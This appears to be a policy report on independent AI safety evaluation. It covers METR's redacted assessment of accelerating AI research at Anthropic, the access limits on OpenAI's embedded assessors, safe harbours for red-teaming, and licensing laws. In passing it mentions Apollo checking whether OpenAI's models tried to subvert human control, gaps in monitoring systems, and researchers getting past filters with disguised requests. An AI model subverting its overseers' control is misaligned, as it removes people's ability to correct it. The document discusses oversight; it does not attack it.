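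Apollo can talk to employees but cannot freely publish what they say. To publish a claim, it must either verify it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. For example, if an engineer mentioned that colleagues had ignored an alarm, Apollo could look for the alarm in the records it could access. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it works least well for incidents that nobody recorded.

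Goodfire's work is the least like a watchdog's. It develops tools for examining the internal workings of AI models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

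### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the first of these five to produce a public report. It examined whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which could make models more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

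METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

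Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but said this was substantially uncertain too.

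According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

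The removed material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of the continuing speed-up, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress down. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.)

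Readers who trust METR therefore learned a great deal, but sceptical readers have little to go on except an index that, on some analyses, shows almost no acceleration. The team member's job talks with Anthropic would have mattered less if readers could have checked the evidence. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

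Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because details of how a leading company trains its models would help competitors move faster, which would add to the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

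The contract could have made abuse harder. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting companies redact only narrowly defined sensitive information and leaving editorial control with the evaluator, so that a company cannot delete a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does not let OpenAI delete findings for that reason, whereas Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic does not seem to have used this right to protect its image, since it left in METR's alarming conclusions.

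METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. The public wording was accurate but omitted this uncertainty. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

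That difference mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a doubling as a warning sign. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the published part of METR's report shows that Anthropic already had. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

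Cotra also shows how much an outsider can infer from a partial report. She reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times now that the easy discoveries have been made. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

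Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

### Does OpenAI's pilot keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and Apollo called its agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained about the assessors' narrow scope in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who help assessors find their blind spots, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

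Apollo's terms support part of her complaint. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a manager's decision would have good reason not to write. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

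OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors will work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Critics had faulted the evaluators' own standard for not covering recent jobs.

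The companies have some reason to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and that companies worry that evaluators will find something that damages them legally or in public. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. These risks are good reasons for secure rooms, vetted staff and limits on what evaluators can take away, but weaker reasons for restricting conversations with employees, because a vetted evaluator who can already read training records learns few extra secrets from an engineer.

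The argument for secrecy is stronger for Slack, where messages about safety are mixed with personal matters, legal advice and unrelated products. OpenAI could still give assessors the channels in which its safety teams discuss alarms. On the evidence so far, the pilot gives its assessors real access but falls well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

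### Whether evaluators should take part

Evaluators who accept these terms can learn things that outsiders can't. Without access, METR would not have found the holes in the two companies' monitoring systems or known that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert human control during internal use, and the evidence needed to answer that question exists only inside OpenAI.

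The argument against taking part is that evaluators lend credibility to companies that can withdraw access at will. A company can tell customers and legislators that independent experts have been inside, and few of them will read the terms. It also chooses what is assessed and whether there will be another assessment. Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who hope to be invited back applies more strongly to embedded evaluators than to ordinary testers, because an embedded evaluator that loses its place can't buy a product and test that instead. Access Now left the Partnership on AI when lending its name in this way brought no change it could see.

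METR's record is the best evidence against the worry that evaluators who harshly criticize a company will lose access to it. In May 2026 METR published a finding that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and in August Anthropic gave METR staff access for a much deeper assessment. But this is one evaluator at one company, during a few months when Anthropic had publicly staked its reputation on openness. Outsiders also cannot see which findings evaluators softened or which proposals companies refused, so the cases that would support the worry are the hardest to find.

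The right to describe an evaluation's limits partly answers the charge that evaluators simply vouch for companies, because they can disclose what a company withheld from them. Facebook never gave outside researchers a comparable account of what its datasets left out. But the limits have to be stated as prominently as the findings, or the company will still benefit from the headline.

It also helps if an evaluator can leave without ending its work. Transluce plans to continue its public research and incident investigations, because it does not think embedded assessments can replace other kinds of oversight. If one of the four left in protest, OpenAI could carry on with the other three and still claim to have embedded assessors. OpenAI would find that claim much harder to make if all four agreed on minimum terms for 2027, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum, and refused to return without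 them.

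## AI safety evaluators: legal protection, political attack and state licensing

An evaluator that rejects a company's terms for inside access can still test the public product through an ordinary account. But it then has no agreement to protect it, and its work can look exactly like abuse. For example, to learn whether a chatbot will help someone write a computer virus, a researcher has to ask it for one, often many times and disguising the request in different ways.

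### The risks of testing without an invitation

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from seeking harmful material or getting around safeguards, so a researcher who does either may be breaking a contract. The company could sue, as X did, but closing the account is quicker and costs nothing. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he found that it would produce near-copies of stills from famous films. A ban also stops a researcher from repeating the test on the next version.

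The federal anti-hacking law, which X used against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people entitled to see information do not break this law by viewing it for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge anyone for good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it concerns security flaws, so a researcher who gets past a filter to test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not qualify.

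American copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt researchers who study the trustworthiness of generative AI, and advised against it. It found that the obstacles they described came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

### A safe harbour for evaluators

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one) for good-faith research that follows the companies' published rules for reporting flaws. More than 100 researchers and advocates backed the idea in an open letter. Since a company cannot tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts, a university or other outside body could vouch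 for researchers in advance, or the company could explain each ban and hear appeals.

The legal promise copies a common practice in computer security, where many firms tell hackers how to report flaws safely. The technical promise is newer and would probably matter more day to day, because researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Neither promise would give researchers more access than a paying customer has.

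Companies have adopted parts of this. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published a model safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 that its clients can adopt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, comes closest to a general commitment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for their tests or publications, provided the evaluators do not disrupt the service, misuse users' data or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. The company cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

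This is a stronger promise than any of OpenAI's embedded assessors has announced, but the company sets the criteria for admitting evaluators, so the promise does little for someone who tests without applying. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the measures policymakers and developers needed to introduce. They wanted to limit protection to auditors who follow established good practice and to avoid a "liability gap". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also describes the legal threat to researchers as current.

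### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can put legal pressure on critics who never test their models. According to NBC News, OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission, and it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its other opponents.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had supported California's AI safety bill, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena at dinner time. It demanded, among other things, his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises. He said OpenAI had asked him to identify every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, and that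 the dispute had made it hard for the group to get insurance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation and that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. The brief makes it reasonable to ask who funded Encode, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill. A hidden link to Musk was less plausible for the Midas Project, which had also criticised xAI, Musk's AI company. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

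A subpoena of this kind can burden a critic much as a SLAPP does, without the company having to claim that the critic did anything wrong. The groups involved were campaigners, not evaluators, but an evaluator's files would be far more attractive to a company in litigation because they may contain its competitors' confidential information.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dispute with three of its researchers is more directly relevant to evaluation. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's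 own investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

They gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
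- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it and they had not.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The joint letter that the three published on 8 October says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

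The letter also denies that they leaked to The Information concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). By 9 October it had not described the violations.

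These accounts conflict less than they appear to. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still tell it something he was not authorised to share, and a company can honestly regard that as a breach of trust. By her own account, Wang's case had nothing to do with METR. Outsiders cannot judge whether Korbak broke a rule without seeing the rule and what he sent, and OpenAI has released neither. Telling METR something is also very different from telling a newspaper. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. The strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename.

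The worst outcome feared in the letter has not happened, since METR is among the embedded assessors that OpenAI signed up in November. The fear of narrower access is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz points out that the new agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge, although there is no evidence that the firings are the reason. The effect on remaining staff may last longer than any narrowing of access. An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to say where to look, and they now know that a colleague whose job was to do this was fired and believes this was why.

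### The charge of effective altruism

Curi reports that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have also drawn political criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its main causes. She also reports that some White House officials and AI executives, whom she does not name, consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies.

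Both complaints have some merit. Coefficient Giving, which supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's disclosed donations, has long been the movement's largest funder, and staff move between companies and evaluators. METR's refusal of company money partly addresses the second complaint but not the first, which is about its staff's beliefs.

Critics worried about effective altruism expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger, while critics worried about company ties expect them to play it down. METR's May review found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, which does not fit the worry about company ties well. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, which does not fit the worry about effective altruism.

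The critics' alternatives would be no more independent. According to Curi, the White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself. An official told her of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would make each laboratory's rivals its reviewers. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Curi also mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients and so has commercial interests.

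A more careful version of the complaint concerns evaluators' ties to company staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. Because they share friends and ideas about which risks matter, they could produce an intellectual "monoculture" that overlooks other harms. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have views about AI, as long as those views do not settle the findings in advance. These concerns are a good argument for adding evaluators with other backgrounds, such as disability experts who test how a product works for disabled people, but a weak argument for excluding METR.

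The attack on the Stanford Internet Observatory also began with claims about its associations and went on to congressional subpoenas and lawsuits. Curi describes only talk, but that talk would matter much more if the same officials could decide who may evaluate AI systems.

### Laws that would require or license evaluation

Several American states have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs). The table compares the main laws with a federal bill and the European code. The American entries draw on Kalkar and colleagues' survey.

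| | Who must undergo evaluation | Who picks the evaluator | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No official body; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | No guarantee listed |
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Nobody | A state agency designates evaluators; companies may hire them | No guarantee listed |
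| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Nobody; companies can volunteer their systems | The consumer protection department approves up to five | No guarantee listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses evaluators | No guarantee listed |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Companies that sign, with exceptions | The company | Access after release, including to the model's reasoning; limited delay to publication |

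Kalkar and colleagues list no rule on payment in the American measures either, so the companies would probably pay. In Illinois, a developer that hires and pays its own auditor every year has the same leverage over it that TRUSTe's clients had over TRUSTe. Whether the auditor still counts as "financially independent" will depend on how the state interprets those words. A strict reading might require something like the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. A loose one might require only that no single client supply most of the auditor's income, a test that TRUSTe would have passed because it had two thousand clients.

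Illinois is nevertheless the only one of the three states that requires companies to undergo evaluation. Its audits cover catastrophic risks, but companies release new models every few months, so a yearly audit may describe one that is already out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

California's law lets evaluators earn a designation by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But companies don't have to give designated evaluators access or let them publish. Adan and colleagues found a similar problem in twelve African evaluation projects, where evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

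Connecticut tries to attract volunteers by letting companies whose systems pass evaluation use the result as "evidentiary support" if they are sued. This benefit also gives companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The risk of lenient evaluations will depend largely on whether the state's five evaluators compete for clients and whether anyone rechecks their work.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state by requiring assessments twice a year from federally licensed evaluators, but Congress has not passed it. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license evaluators. It would also make them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Had such immunity covered groups like Media Matters, it would have spared that organization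 most of its legal costs, but it would also protect careless evaluators. Immunity that covered honest findings but not negligent testing would preserve more of the incentive that liability gives client-paid certifiers to be strict.

The European code has the most detailed rules on access but the least strict on who evaluates. A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, but it chooses the evaluators. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, it must give other evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, which they need to find out what the model could do if someone removed its protections.

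### Whether a licence protects independence

A licence could help evaluators if the law required companies to hire a licensed one. A company that disliked a report could then switch evaluators but would still have to hire one. A licence could also carry rights that METR and Apollo now have to negotiate for. Kalkar and colleagues want an evaluator to state in advance what evidence it needs, and an arbitration authority to make binding decisions when a company refuses to provide it. If evidence is still missing, the evaluator should be able to report that it cannot reach a conclusion, so that the company gains nothing by withholding evidence.

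Michigan's auditor general had authority over the state's unemployment agency but not over FAST Enterprises, the outside company the agency relied on for data from its automated system. When the auditor asked for data, the agency could not supply credible and complete information in time. A law that covers only the firm using an AI model could fail in the same way.

The drawback of licensing is that whoever grants a licence can also refuse or revoke it. Ohio's proposed law, HB 628, would let the state attorney general license evaluators and withdraw a licence if an evaluator's independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete. These are sensible grounds, but applying them takes judgement, and attorneys general are politicians who could use that power for political ends. If the Texas attorney general had held power over a licence for Media Matters, revoking it would have been a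 simpler way to attack the group than demanding documents, and he might have presented the revocation as a technical decision about methods.

Federal licensing carries a similar risk on a larger scale. The FRONTIER AI Act would put licensing under the Commerce Department, which answers to the White House, where some officials already consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the industry. They could act on that view without public attacks, by writing independence criteria that exclude groups with effective altruist donors but admit consultants that sell other services to AI companies. A later administration could reverse those criteria.

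Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to put some distance between politicians and evaluators. The government would approve its standards, and the body would decide which evaluators keep their accreditation. Politics has still affected the accounting board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, removed the board's chairman in 2021 after a change of president, and pushed out the next chair in 2025 after another. The board kept inspecting auditors throughout, so the arrangement seems to protect its work better than its leadership.

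Licensing could also give companies a way to remove evaluators they dislike. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators that mishandle a company's secrets should lose their designation. Without some penalty, no company would open its systems. But when OpenAI fired three researchers for mishandling information, it did not say publicly what they had done, and a company could make an equally vague complaint against an evaluator whose report it disliked. The licensing body would need to see the evidence, let the evaluator answer it, and give reasons that a court could review.

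Licensing would do least harm if it decided only whose evaluations satisfy a legal duty, and left everyone else free to test and publish. None of the laws in the table appears to stop unlicensed groups from doing so. California's registration rule could come closer to stopping them, depending on whom the state counts as an auditor. Expensive rules would be a subtler barrier, because a four-person non-profit cannot afford the compliance department that Accenture can. Several licensing authorities would also be safer than one, because an evaluator that lost its standing in one state could still work under another's law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would weaken that protection by overriding some state AI laws.
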